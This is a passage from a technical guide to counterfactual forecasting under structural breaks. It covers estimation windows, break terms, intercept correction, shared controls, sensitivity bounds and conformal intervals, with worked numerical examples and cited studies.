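In Bai and Wang's application to California's tobacco-control programme, whose first treated year was 1989, a Chow test rejects stable loadings in that year ($F = 16.84$, $p < 0.001$). But when they search over all possible dates, the largest $F$ statistic is in 1984, five years before the programme. In their study of West Germany after reunification, the largest is in 1993, two years after the first treated year. They treat these tests as support for allowing the loadings to change.

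The dates are also relevant to the cause of the change. The German date is consistent with an effect that built up gradually. The Californian change is harder to attribute to the programme because its estimated date is before the programme began, although an estimated break date can be wrong by several years.

An earlier break would also bias the estimated effect. Suppose a state's loading was 1.0 for 14 years and 0.8 for the five years before a programme that had no effect. If the factor varies equally in both periods, one regression on all 19 years gives a loading of about 0.95. A regression on the data after the programme began gives 0.8, so the analyst attributes to the programme a fall of 0.15 that happened before it started. The confidence interval does not allow for this bias. Using only the last five years before the programme would remove the bias, but five annual observations would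 give a very imprecise estimate.

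## Adapting the forecast to a known or suspected break

When a series breaks before the intervention, the analyst must decide how much of the older data to keep. Older data make the estimates more precise but bias them towards a process that no longer exists. The analyst can also model the change directly, but this requires estimating extra parameters from a short stretch of data. Both adjustments use the target series only up to the forecast origin, so any correction after that date has to come from the controls.

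### How much old data to keep

Suppose a series has a constant mean and independent daily noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The mean shifts by $b$ after 100 days, and the intervention begins 20 days later. The average of the last 20 days is an unbiased estimate of the new mean, with a variance of $\sigma^2/20$. The average of all 120 days has a variance of only $\sigma^2/120$, but it misses the new mean by 100/120 of the shift. Keeping everything gives the lower mean squared error if

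$$\left(\frac{100}{120}\right)^2 b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{120} < \frac{\sigma^2}{20},$$

which requires a shift smaller than about $0.245\sigma$. That threshold is exactly one standard error of the estimated shift, which is the average of the last 20 days minus the average of the first 100. A 5 per cent test with a known break date would detect such a shift only 17 per cent of the time, so the analyst will seldom know which side of the threshold the series is on.

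The analyst could also keep some of the old days, or keep them all but give them less weight. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated mean, in units of $\sigma^2$.

| Shift, in noise s.d. | All 120 days | Last 20 days | Best single window | Best weighting of old and new days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.050 | 0.015 (all days) | 0.014 |
| 0.245 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.040 (14 old days) | 0.029 |
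| 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 0.048 (2 old days) | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0.703 | 0.050 | 0.050 (1 old day) | 0.048 |

The last two columns are upper limits on what is achievable, because reaching them requires knowing the size of the shift. Even these limits offer only small gains once the shift exceeds half a noise standard deviation, but the loss from keeping all the data grows quickly.

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, derive the same trade-off for regressions. The best window includes more old data when the shift is small, when few observations follow it, or when the noise became larger at the break. Their methods for a break of unknown size or date include choosing the window that would have best forecast the last part of the record, and averaging the forecasts from many windows. They expect a single window to work well after a large, clear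 break, and averaging to work better after a small one. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2011), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, directly derive the best weights for past observations. For a process that changes a little all the time, these are the weights of exponential smoothing, which the local level model already uses.

*Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) turns the threshold into a test. It tests whether the parameters changed by enough for the post-break forecast to be more accurate, whereas an ordinary break test checks only whether they changed at all. With a known break date, the 5 per cent critical value rises from 3.84 to 7.00. In the example, the estimated shift would have to exceed 0.65 noise standard deviations, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary test. If the date is unknown, the shift must be larger still,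 because misdating the break makes the post-break estimates less accurate. *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017), a plain-language summary of this research, describes a break worth modelling as very large.

Boot and Pick applied their test to a large set of American macroeconomic and financial series. It found breaks two to three times less often than a standard test for a break at an unknown date, and modelling only those breaks gave more accurate forecasts on average.

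However, mean squared error is an incomplete guide for a counterfactual forecast, because it does not measure how often the interval covers the true effect. At the threshold of $0.245\sigma$, both estimates of the mean have the same mean squared error. If the analyst uses them to estimate the average effect over 180 days, the interval based on the last 20 days covers the true value 95 per cent of the time. The interval based on all 120 days is half as wide and is centred on a biased forecast, so it covers the true value only 59 per cent of the time. An analyst who keeps old data for precision should therefore widen the interval to allow for the shift.

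Long horizons also increase the error that comes from discarding data. In the running example, suppose the level also has a drift that is constant except for a single change of 0.02 a day, 60 days before the forecast origin. Estimating the drift from a full year of data would bias the forecast for day 180 by about 3.0. Using only the last 60 days removes the bias, but uncertainty about the drift then adds an error with a standard deviation of about 2.3, more than the 1.35 from all other sources. Discarding the older data lowers the mean squared error only if the drift has changed by more than 0.014 a day, or 2.5 over the 180 days.

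### Step and slope terms

A step term lets the mean differ before and after the break date. If the model contains nothing else, this gives the same forecast as discarding the data from before the break. In a larger model, a step term wastes less data because the analyst can still use the whole record to estimate the seasonal pattern and the control coefficients.

Estimating a change of slope as well as a step makes the forecast much less precise. With 20 days of data after the break, estimating only a step gives an estimated mean with a standard deviation of $0.22\sigma$ at every horizon. If the analyst also estimates a new slope from those 20 days, the standard deviation of the estimated mean 30 days ahead is $1.55\sigma$.

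Adding a step can also improve a model's fit to the past but worsen its forecasts. Castle and colleagues fitted a simple autoregression, which predicts each value from the previous one, to monthly UK output in 2019 and 2020. The model fitted the lockdown months very poorly but forecast the next 18 months well, one month at a time. Adding three one-month terms and four steps gave a close fit but much worse forecasts.

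Their explanation is that the lockdowns changed how strongly each month's output depended on the previous month's. A model without break terms copes with such a change by pushing its estimate of persistence towards one. It then forecasts from the latest value and barely returns to the old mean. The steps remove that pressure but still impose a single degree of persistence on the whole record. Castle and colleagues therefore multiply each selected step by the previous value of the series and add the products to the model:

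$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 y_{t-1} + \beta_2 S_t + \beta_3 S_t\,y_{t-1} + e_t,$$

where $S_t$ is 1 up to the break and 0 afterwards. Take the earlier example in which the intercept stays at 200 and persistence falls from 0.8 to 0.75, lowering the mean from 1,000 to 800. The right coefficients are then $\beta_0 = 200$, $\beta_1 = 0.75$, $\beta_2 = 0$ and $\beta_3 = 0.05$. The product term captures the whole change, and a step alone cannot.

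### Coefficients, volatility and regimes that change

The analyst can let a parameter vary throughout the record instead of dating the break. Suppose the target equals a control series multiplied by a coefficient, plus noise of 50 visits a day. The control runs at about 1,000 visits a day, and the coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.7 30 days before the forecast origin. A fixed coefficient estimated from a full year would make the forecast 92 visits a day too high. A coefficient allowed to take daily steps of 0.005 would adjust to most of the change by the origin, leaving a bias of about 5 visits a day.

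Allowing the coefficient to keep drifting widens the forecast interval. The model's standard deviation for day 180 is 85 visits, but 52 would be enough if the fall was a single event and the coefficient stays constant afterwards. A drifting coefficient therefore suits a relationship that changes often better than one that has changed once.

Pesaran and Timmermann show that after a volatility break in which the noise has grown but the coefficients have not changed, the analyst should estimate the coefficients from the full record and the size of the noise from the recent data alone. For a long forecast, the analyst must also decide how long the larger shocks will last. If the level shocks in the running example tripled shortly before the forecast origin, for instance, the analyst would have to decide how long they will stay that large.

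| Assumption about the larger shocks | Error s.d. on day 180 |
|---|---|
| They stop at the forecast origin | 1.35 |
| Their extra variance halves every 30 days | 2.30 |
| They last throughout the forecast | 4.03 |

A model with time-varying volatility uses past periods of high volatility to estimate how quickly such periods fade. If the record contains only one, the estimate depends mostly on the analyst's prior.

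Regime-switching models treat a break as a move between a few recurring states. Suppose a site's mean has just fallen from 1,000 visits to 800, and the model gives a 1 per cent chance each day of switching from either state to the other. Its forecast is 845 visits after 30 days and 897 after 180, whereas a step model would stay at 800. The regime-switching forecast is better if such falls usually reverse. If this fall is permanent, the forecast for day 180 is 97 visits too high. *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2011) points out that these models rely on regularities in past breaks, so they offer little help with a kind of break that has not happened before.

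Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared break models on 60 macroeconomic series and found that none was consistently best. Modelling the break process formally was important for many series, but a simple rolling window did well enough for many others.

### Forecasting through an unfinished break

A step represents the whole change as happening at once. Katz (2026), in *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, tested a gradual alternative on Airbnb data. The data give the share of fees from bookings made in the same month as the stay, one month ahead, and so on up to nine months or more. From March 2020, the pandemic shifted customers sharply towards booking late.

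Katz's model estimates which shares gained or lost, by how much, and how quickly. If $\ell$ is the last month before the break, the proportion of the shift completed by a later month $t$ is

$$w_t = \frac{g(\kappa(t-\tau)) - g(\kappa(\ell-\tau))}{1 - g(\kappa(\ell-\tau))}, \qquad g(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\kappa$ sets the speed and $\tau$ the timing. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\tau$ two months after $\ell$, the shift is 17 per cent complete after one month, 43 per cent after two and 86 per cent after four. The same curve can also change the amount of random variation, so the model allows for a volatility break as well.

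Katz made forecasts for four world regions from each month between July 2020 and January 2021 and checked how often the 80 per cent intervals contained the recorded shares.

| Months ahead | Forecasts | No break term | Step | Gradual shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 53.6% | 66.1% | 79.6% |
| 3 | 20 | 39.0% | 57.5% | 75.0% |
| 6 | 8 | 43.8% | 56.3% | 75.0% |

Ignoring the break left the intervals far too narrow, and modelling it as a step only partly corrected this. The step model's central forecasts were still about as accurate as the gradual model's one month ahead, and by Katz's main measure more accurate at three and six months. The shift was largely complete by then, so a flat new level was a good approximation.

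The advantage in coverage also depended on the shape of the change. Katz repeated the test on lengths of stay in three of the regions, where bookings of four weeks or more surged in 2020 and then partly fell back, a reversal that the gradual model cannot represent. The step's one-month intervals covered 83.0 per cent of outcomes and the gradual model's covered 85.7 per cent, but the step gave more accurate central forecasts.

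Making the model more flexible did not improve its forecasts. In the booking data, Katz let every share's past affect every other share, which added 144 parameters. One-month coverage fell to 44.6 per cent, and the central forecasts became less accurate than those of the model with no break term.

These tests were easier than a counterfactual forecast would be, because Katz re-estimated the models each month and the later forecasts drew on up to ten months of data from after the break. All the forecasts also concern one pandemic, so they provide much less evidence than 28 independent trials would.

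### Combining several shapes: the Texas abortion law

An analyst who does not know the shape of a break can fit several possible shapes and weight them. *Interrupted Time Series Analysis Of Count Data With Nuisance Interruptions* applies this approach, called stacking, to Texas's 2021 ban on most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy. The pandemic had disturbed the record of pregnancies about 16 months before the ban, so discarding the earlier data would have left only eight two-month periods before the ban.

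If $p_k$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to the next $M$ observations, given those up to time $i$, stacking chooses the weights $w_k$ that maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sum_k w_k\,p_k\!\left(y_{i+1},\dots,y_{i+M} \mid y_1,\dots,y_i\right), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

The researchers first tested the method on simulated counts with 39 periods, a disturbance at period 20 and an intervention at period 30. The disturbance was either a lasting step or a mixture of two sine waves. The stacked models included the step but not the sine-wave mixture. The researchers ran 500 simulations in each of 12 settings and checked how often each method's 95 per cent interval contained the true cumulative effect. The table covers the versions that forecast from pre-intervention data alone.

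| Method | Lowest coverage | Highest coverage | Settings with at least 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 36% | 99.8% | 10 of 12 |
| CausalImpact | 0.4% | 100% | 8 of 12 |
| No term for the disturbance | 0% | 94.5% | 3 of 12 |
| Step and slope | 0% | 70% | 0 of 12 |

Stacking was clearly the most reliable method, but it could still forecast badly. Its worst result came when none of the models in the set matched the shape of the disturbance. The step-and-slope model did badly even when the true disturbance was a step, which that model includes as a special case. One likely reason is that it extrapolated a slope estimated from only ten periods.

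The evidence on bias is weaker. The researchers describe stacking as unbiased because its average error was never significantly different from zero. But even after 500 simulations, those averages had standard errors of roughly 600 to 3,100 events, so a substantial bias could have gone unnoticed. In the setting where coverage was lowest, the average error was −5,271 for stacking (standard error 2,713) and 18,685 for CausalImpact (standard error 8,009).

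Some rows of results may also carry the wrong setting label. The shape of a disturbance cannot matter when its strength is zero, so the two shapes should then give the same results. Yet with no disturbance and no intervention effect, the model without a disturbance term has 92.5 per cent coverage under one label and 50 per cent under the other. The published equations cannot explain this difference, so it is safer to compare methods within a setting than to compare settings.

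The researchers built their 98 Texas models by combining 14 possible shapes for the pandemic's effect with seven sets of other predictors. The shapes included steps, slopes, delayed and fading effects, and curves that followed recorded cases or deaths. Four versions of the analysis gave estimates of between 35,000 and 43,000 extra documented pregnancies by June 2023. All four 95 per cent intervals include zero, and one runs from −55,000 to 152,000. The estimated probability of any increase ranged from 76 to 90 per cent.

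Stacking also has a limit that more simulations would not remove. The 14 shapes include a step that lasts and a step that ends when the ban begins. These are identical until the ban, so the pre-ban data cannot be used to choose between them. Their counterfactuals differ, because the first keeps the pandemic's effect in the forecast and the second removes it. The same is true of the slope and of the step and slope combined. Whatever weights the procedure assigns, how the pandemic's effect developed after the ban is therefore an assumption.

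### Intercept correction and differencing

Forecasters often prefer a quicker remedy that needs no model of the break. One is intercept correction, which adds the latest one-step error to the forecast. If a model forecasts 1,000 visits a day and yesterday's count was 1,200, the corrected forecast for today is 1,200. Differencing has a similar effect because it forecasts the change from the latest value instead of a return to the old mean.

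For a series with a constant mean, a shift of $b$ leaves the uncorrected forecast with a mean squared error of $\sigma^2 + b^2$. Adding yesterday's forecast error to today's forecast removes the bias but also adds yesterday's noise, which makes the mean squared error $2\sigma^2$. This correction therefore reduces the mean squared error only if the shift is larger than one standard deviation of the noise. Using the average of the last $r$ errors instead lowers the mean squared error to $\sigma^2(1 + 1/r)$, provided that all $r$ days come after the shift.

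Castle, Clements and Hendry tried these corrections on UK output during the 2008–09 recession. They estimated models on quarterly data from 1958 to 2007 and forecast one quarter at a time to mid-2011. The models that best fitted the earlier data made large errors. With intercept correction or differencing, the same models showed no significant forecast failure, although their forecast intervals were wider. One model, which forecast output, inflation and interest rates from each other's past values, went from among the worst to among the best after differencing.

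Correction did not improve unemployment forecasts for 2009 to 2014, when the uncorrected model already performed well. That model linked unemployment to the gap between the real interest rate and the real growth rate, using annual data starting in 1865. Methods that adapt quickly did better in two earlier periods when unemployment did shift, 1944–49 and 1975–80. Correction can therefore reduce errors after a shift, but it increases them when no shift has happened.

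A counterfactual analyst can use the same corrections at the forecast origin, but the correction made there applies to the whole horizon. *Robust approaches to forecasting*, by Castle, Clements and Hendry, examines how such methods perform when the latest data contain measurement errors or one-off shocks as well as shifts. A full correction carries all of any error in the last day's record into every later forecast, while the filter in the running example carries 62 per cent of it.

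Correcting a drift is riskier still. In the running example, an analyst could take the last day's change as the new drift. Random noise gives that change a standard deviation of 0.17, which becomes an error of about 31 after 180 days. If left uncorrected, the drift break of 0.02 a day would cause a bias of only 3.6. Averaging the change over 30 days reduces the error to 3.4, about as large as the bias.

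### Why these corrections stop at the intervention

An ordinary forecaster would keep using the latest errors to correct the forecast after the origin. A counterfactual analyst who does the same will remove the effect from the estimate, because those errors now contain it. Suppose a campaign adds 200 visits a day to a site that would otherwise have 1,000 a day, with no noise. The table shows the effect the analyst would estimate.

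| Day of campaign | Forecast fixed at the origin | Intercept correction every day | Local level filter updated every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 0 | 76 |
| 3 | 200 | 0 | 29 |

If a location shift had caused the same gap, the daily correction would be right from day 2 and the fixed forecast would be wrong. More complex methods have the same weakness if they are still updated with data from the target. A regime-switching model would treat the campaign as a new regime, and a model with a drifting coefficient would attribute the extra visits to the control. A model with time-varying volatility would treat an irregular effect as larger background shocks.

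The analyst can avoid this by specifying the effect's shape in advance, but in the C-ARIMA simulations that approach performed badly when the shape was wrong.

### Controls that share the break

The controls keep supplying untreated data after the intervention, so they are the main remaining source of correction. If a break moves the target by $b_y$ and a control by $b_x$, and the control's coefficient is $\beta$, the remaining bias is

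$$b_y - \beta\,b_x.$$

Suppose a market slump cuts visits to a control website by 250 a day and the coefficient is 0.8, so the forecast for the target falls by 200. If the slump also cuts the target's untreated visits by 200, the forecast has no bias. If it cuts them by only 150, the forecast is 50 visits too low and the analyst credits the campaign with 50 visits too many.

The unemployment forecasts succeeded partly for this reason. Growth collapsed in the recession, but real interest rates fell too, so the gap between them moved much less than growth did. A model based on growth alone forecast a large rise in unemployment that did not happen. The choice of control therefore mattered more than any later correction.

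As Hendry and Mizon found, a control corrects for a shift only if the control itself shifts. How much it helps depends on how closely its unexpected movements match the target's. If the two series' forecast errors have a correlation of $r$, the best use of the control multiplies the standard deviation of the target's error by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A correlation of 0.8 reduces it by 40 per cent, and a correlation of 0.3 by only 5 per cent. The correlation may differ between ordinary days and breaks. Two shops in the same town may have unrelated daily sales, yet both lose sales when a factory closes. Past breaks that hit both series are the best evidence of how they will respond to another, but a record rarely contains more than a few.

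Controls can also help with a volatility break. If the larger shocks affect the target and the controls in the usual proportion, the controls account for them and the original interval remains valid. If the shocks affect only the target, the controls cannot account for them or show that they have grown. If the controls' own shocks triple, the analyst may widen the target's interval by a similar factor, which is a reasonable precaution but assumes that the target's own shocks also grew.

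A control that fits closely before the intervention may not share a later break. Shi, Xi and Xie (2025), in *A Synthetic Business Cycle Approach to Counterfactual Analysis with Nonstationary Macroeconomic Data*, warn that unrelated series with wandering trends can appear to track each other closely for years. A weighted average of such series may closely match the target before the intervention but have no power to predict it afterwards.

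Their method splits every series into a trend and a shorter-term cycle. They forecast the target's trend from its own history and use the controls only for the cycle because, they argue, countries share recessions more reliably than long-run growth. In simulations, this made the forecasts much more accurate when the trends were unrelated, and it still performed well when some of the trends were linked. They also applied the method to German reunification and to Hong Kong's return to China in 1997. Their method and a standard synthetic control both fitted the data from before each event well but gave different counterfactuals afterwards. In placebo tests, the standard method's forecasts drifted away from the actual data, while theirs stayed close to it.

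The remedy gives up part of the correction that controls can provide. If growth slows permanently in every country after the intervention, the controls will show the slowdown, but the target's forecast will continue at the old rate to the extent that the method treats the slowdown as trend. The analyst therefore has to choose between using the controls only for the cycle, which guards against coincidental trends, and using them for the trend as well, which guards against a shared drift break. The pre-intervention fit cannot settle the choice, so the analyst needs a reason from outside the data to believe that the series share a trend.

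## Choosing the horizon and stating how large a break would matter

No choice of window, break term or control rules out a break after the intervention. The analyst can limit its effect by fixing the horizon before seeing any results, and can then state how large a break it would take to overturn the conclusion.

### Fixing the horizon in advance

The horizon should be the longest one the analyst can defend with evidence from before the intervention. That evidence includes the forecast's precision. Suppose an effect of 2.0 a day would repay the cost of a campaign in the running example, where level and observation noise are both 0.1 a day. The standard deviation of the forecast error must be at most 2.0/2.8, or 0.71, for the 95 per cent interval to have an 80 per cent chance of excluding zero. The forecast meets that condition until day 49, and by day 102 the chance has fallen to one half.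 If placebo forecasts have larger errors than the model implies, the analyst should use those errors instead, which will shorten the horizon.

Known events may shorten the horizon further. Cho ended the study of the *Heller* ruling after four months, just before the November 2008 presidential election, because Barack Obama's victory might have led people to buy guns for fear of new restrictions. In a study of all-women police stations opened in the Indian state of Haryana in 2015, Cho used two months of later data although two years were available. The window for studying how Russia's 2022 invasion affected Ukrainian politicians' Facebook posts was one month.

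An analyst who chooses the horizon after seeing the results will too often find effects that don't exist. In the running example, an analyst who tested at the end of each of six months and reported any significant month would find an effect in about 15 per cent of campaigns that had none. The analyst should therefore choose one horizon as the main result before seeing the results, and report the others beside it.

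The shorter horizons are worth reporting because they need weaker assumptions. Botosaru and colleagues define a separate effect for each horizon, and they rule out unforecastable common shocks only between the intervention and the date being evaluated. Such a shock in the fourth month invalidates the six-month estimate but not the one-month estimate.

### The smallest break that overturns the result

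Let $\hat\phi_h$ be a positive estimated effect on day $h$, $\text{SD}_h$ the standard deviation of the forecast error without a break, and $s$ the number of days between the break and day $h$. The 95 per cent interval just reaches zero if the untreated series has a location shift of $b^*$, a drift break of $d^*$ a day, or level noise multiplied by $c^*$, where

$$b^* = \hat\phi_h - 1.96\,\text{SD}_h, \qquad d^* = \frac{b^*}{s}, \qquad c^* = \sqrt{1 + \frac{(\hat\phi_h/1.96)^2 - \text{SD}_h^2}{s\,\sigma_\mu^2}}.$$

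A location shift or drift break has this effect only if it raises the untreated series, because the forecast is then too low. Noisier shocks widen the interval in both directions. For a coefficient break, the analyst divides $b^*$ by the control's value on day $h$.

Suppose the estimated effect on day 180 is 3.0. The standard deviation of the error is 1.35, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.36 to 5.64 and excludes zero. For the interval to reach zero, the error variance would have to rise from 1.816 to $(3.0/1.96)^2 = 2.343$. If the noise changes on day 90, the remaining 90 shocks must supply the extra 0.527, which gives

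$$c^* = \sqrt{1 + \frac{0.527}{90 \times 0.01}} = 1.26.$$

A 26 per cent rise in level noise is therefore enough, as is a drift break of $0.36/90$, or about 0.004 a day. An earlier break can be smaller and still be enough.

| Day the break begins | Rise in level noise | Drift break, per day | Location shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (launch) | 14% | 0.002 | 0.36 |
| 60 | 20% | 0.003 | 0.36 |
| 90 | 26% | 0.004 | 0.36 |
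| 150 | 66% | 0.012 | 0.36 |

These breaks are too small to detect reliably. Even on an untreated series, a variance-ratio test with a year of earlier errors and 90 later ones would miss the 26 per cent rise more than half the time. A drift break of 0.004 would take about 26 years to detect, by the same calculation that gave 375 days for a break of 0.02. Even if the drift is constant, an estimate from a year of data has a standard deviation of 0.005 a day, which is larger than the break. If the analyst has to estimate the drift from that year, the interval for day 180 runs from −0.2 to 6.2, so it includes zero even without a break.

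It takes a smaller break to make the interval include zero than to explain the whole estimate. To explain the whole estimate, with a true effect of zero and ordinary errors cancelling out, the drift would have to change by 0.033 a day from day 90, or the level would have to jump by 3.0. Readers need to know both break sizes, because a plausible break may be large enough to make the interval include zero but too small to explain most of the estimate.

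Repeating the calculation at several horizons shows where the evidence is strongest. Suppose the estimates in this study were 1.6 on day 30, 2.6 on day 90 and 3.0 on day 180. The last two columns of the table give the size of the smallest break that would overturn the conclusion if the break began at launch.

| Day | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Rise in level noise | Drift break, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
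| 30 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 2.7 | 47% | 0.017 |
| 90 | 2.6 | 0.7 to 4.5 | 39% | 0.008 |
| 180 | 3.0 | 0.4 to 5.6 | 14% | 0.002 |

The largest estimate, at day 180, is the easiest to overturn. An analyst who had chosen day 180 as the main horizon would still have to report that estimate as the main result, but readers could see from the table that the case for some effect in the first three months is stronger.

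### Building possible breaks into the interval

An analyst who can put a probability on a break can include it in the interval. Suppose that on each day there is a chance $p$ that the level noise is multiplied by $c$ and stays there. The shock $i$ days after the origin is larger if a break has already happened, which has probability $1-(1-p)^i$. The variance of the error becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(e_h) = P + h\,\sigma_\mu^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + (c^2-1)\,\sigma_\mu^2\sum_{i=0}^{h-1}\left[1-(1-p)^i\right].$$

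With a 0.1 per cent daily chance that the noise triples, an average of 15.2 of the 180 daily shocks follow a break. They add $8 \times 0.01 \times 15.2 = 1.22$ to the variance and raise the standard deviation on day 180 from 1.35 to 1.74, although the chance of any break in that time is only 16 per cent.

Multiplying 1.74 by 1.96 does not in general give a correct interval, because the errors no longer follow a normal distribution. In 84 per cent of cases there is no break and the standard deviation is still 1.35. In the other 16 per cent it is larger, reaching 4.0 if the break comes at the start. The mixture has heavy tails, so very large errors are more common, and moderately large ones rarer, than in a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. A normal interval meant to cover 80 per cent of outcomes covers about 85 per cent, and one meant to cover 99 per cent covers about 97.7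 per cent.

At the 95 per cent level the two mistakes cancel here by luck, and the normal interval of 3.4 either side is almost exactly right. But if the daily chance were 0.02 per cent and the noise rose tenfold, the standard deviation would be 2.23 and the normal interval would extend 4.4 either side, when 3.0 is enough.

The analyst can avoid the problem by simulating many paths. On each day of each path, the analyst draws whether a break occurs, then draws the level shock with the current noise. The analyst then adds the error in the starting level and the observation noise, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the errors. The same simulation can include drift breaks if the analyst specifies how large they tend to be. In the example, the interval for the effect of 3.0 becomes −0.4 to 6.4.

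The result depends heavily on $p$, which the record may barely constrain. One year without a break is compatible with a rate as high as three breaks a year, and at that rate the standard deviation on day 180 would be about 2.9. The analyst should show the interval for several values of $p$.

### How far curves that agree before the intervention can diverge

Some methods restrict the untreated path directly, so the analyst doesn't need to assign a probability to breaks. For example, the path might be allowed to rise or fall by at most 0.02 a day. Two such paths that agree until the launch can be $2 \times 0.02 \times 180 = 7.2$ apart on day 180, even though both fit the earlier data equally well.

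Cho derives a limit of this kind for Gaussian process regression. The method uses a kernel, a formula for how closely the values of the untreated curve at two dates should be related. The kernel also assigns each curve a complexity score, which is low for the smooth shapes the kernel favours and high for rougher ones. The analyst allows only curves with a score of at most $B$, the complexity budget. If the earlier observations contain no noise, the largest possible gap at a later date $t$ between two allowed curves that agree on every earlier observation is

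$$\omega_B(t) = 2B\sqrt{V_t},$$

where $V_t$ is the variance that the Gaussian process itself reports for the curve at that date. With a budget of 1, the method's forecast is therefore wrong by at most $\sqrt{V_t}$.

No other method can guarantee a smaller error from the same data. Two allowed curves can be zero at every earlier date and then separate, one upwards and the other downwards. Because the earlier data are identical, any method makes the same forecast for both curves, and that forecast is wrong by at least half the gap for at least one of them. A longer record does not remove this uncertainty, because it only adds observations from before the intervention.

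The guarantee holds only for curves within the budget, and Cho says that the data cannot estimate the budget a counterfactual needs. That budget depends heavily on the kernel. For the national series of handgun checks, a straight-line trend needs a budget of 0.96 under a kernel with smooth, seasonal and linear parts, but 3.52 under one with only the smooth part. An analyst who used the second kernel with a budget of 1 would make the allowance for extrapolation about 3.5 times too small. Under that kernel $V_t$ also stops growing at long horizons, so the band stops widening where the forecast is least certain.

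The class of curves that Cho's kernels allow excludes structural breaks. The curves are continuous, so a location shift does not fit within any finite budget, and they are smooth, so they cannot have the corner that a drift break makes. Cho's decomposition of the error puts a break in a separate term, for an unobserved influence that takes values after the intervention that it never took before. The bound does not cover that term, so the band measures only how uncertain the forecast is if the old smooth pattern continues.

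### Bounds based on earlier departures

*A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2022) uses past departures from the model to bound how large future ones could be. It studies difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. This method usually assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the intervention. Let $\delta_t$ be the gap that would have opened between them by period $t$ anyway, with $\delta_0 = 0$ in the last period before the intervention. The estimated effect is the true effect plus $\delta_t$.

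Their relative-magnitude bound limits each later step in $\delta$ to $\bar M$ times the largest earlier one:

$$|\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t| \;\le\; \bar M \,\max_{s<0}\,|\delta_{s+1}-\delta_s| \qquad \text{for every } t \ge 0.$$

The assumption is that the disturbance to the comparison in any one period after the intervention is at most $\bar M$ times as strong as the worst disturbance before it. Rambachan and Roth suggest $\bar M = 1$ as a natural benchmark when the numbers of periods before and after are similar, and they recommend reporting results for a range of values. The smallest value of $\bar M$ at which the interval includes zero corresponds to the overturning break.

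An analyst can apply the bound to a forecast of a single series by treating the errors of placebo forecasts as the earlier departures. *Sensitivity Analysis*, part of the guide to fect, a software package for counterfactual estimators, similarly adapts the bound by using the package's pre-intervention estimates as the benchmark.

In a year of the running example, the largest monthly movement of the level is typically about 1.05. With $\bar M = 1$, six such months in the same direction could move the untreated series by 6.3. An estimated effect of 3.0 in the sixth month would exceed the bound only if $\bar M$ were below 0.48, and allowing for observation noise would lower that threshold further. The bound of 6.3 is much wider than the model's interval of ±2.64 because it allows every month to move as far as the largest one, all in the same direction. If good controls reduced the largest monthly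 departure to 0.3, the bound at $\bar M = 1$ would be 1.8, and the effect would exceed the bound for any $\bar M$ below 1.67.

A wide bound still doesn't protect against a break unlike anything in the record. A few quiet years give a small maximum, and two or three times that maximum may still be smaller than the break a pandemic causes. The maximum also tends to grow as the record lengthens, so the same $\bar M$ is a stricter assumption in a short study than in a long one.

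When the main worry is a slow trend, Rambachan and Roth instead limit how much the slope of $\delta$ can change between periods:

$$|(\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t)-(\delta_t-\delta_{t-1})| \;\le\; M.$$

If $M$, the most the slope can change from one period to the next, is 0, the earlier trend must continue in a straight line. Otherwise it can depart from that line by up to $M\,h(h+1)/2$ after $h$ periods, or $21M$ after six months. If the earlier trend was flat, a six-month effect of 3.0 exceeds this departure as long as $M$ is no more than 0.14 a month. This restriction suits gradual change, but a sudden location shift violates it unless $M$ is at least as large as the shift.

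Knowing the direction of a break can narrow either bound. If a rival website closes during a campaign, the closure can hardly reduce visits to the advertiser, so the analyst can rule out negative values of $\delta$ from that cause. The true effect is then no larger than the estimate, apart from sampling error. The HonestDiD software computes intervals under these restrictions and allows for noise in the estimated departures, which matters when there are few earlier periods.

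### Conformal and synthetic-control intervals

Conformal methods build intervals from the ranking of past errors and do not assume that errors are normally distributed. With 99 past errors, for example, the analyst sorts them from smallest to largest in absolute size and uses the 95th as the interval's half-width. If the new error is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking, the interval contains the outcome 95 per cent of the time.

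Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2017), in *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls*, apply this idea to interventions. The analyst assumes an effect, subtracts it from the observed outcomes, fits the counterfactual model to all periods, and then compares the residuals after the intervention with those from other stretches of the record. If the later residuals are unusually large, the analyst rejects the assumed effect. The confidence interval consists of the effects that are not rejected.

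The series may have trends, provided the model's errors are stationary and only weakly related over long gaps. The distribution of the errors must also stay the same after the intervention, which the researchers call the key identifying assumption. A volatility break violates it. Suppose there are 19 independent errors before the intervention and one after it, and the intervention has no effect but the noise triples when it begins. The last error will be the largest of the 20 nearly half the time, and each time it is, a 5 per cent test will wrongly report an effect.

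Long horizons are also a problem because Chernozhukov and colleagues have in mind studies with few periods after the intervention compared with the number before. A year of earlier data and a 180-day campaign together contain only three separate stretches of 180 days, too few for a useful ranking. In the running example, the errors of a fixed forecast are not stationary because the level wanders, so the method would need controls that follow the level closely enough that the remaining errors are stable. In their later work on average effects, Chernozhukov and colleagues allow the target and controls to share any pattern of non-stationarity. But their simulations show that the inference can fail when the model is wrong, the data are non-stationary and the earlier record is short.

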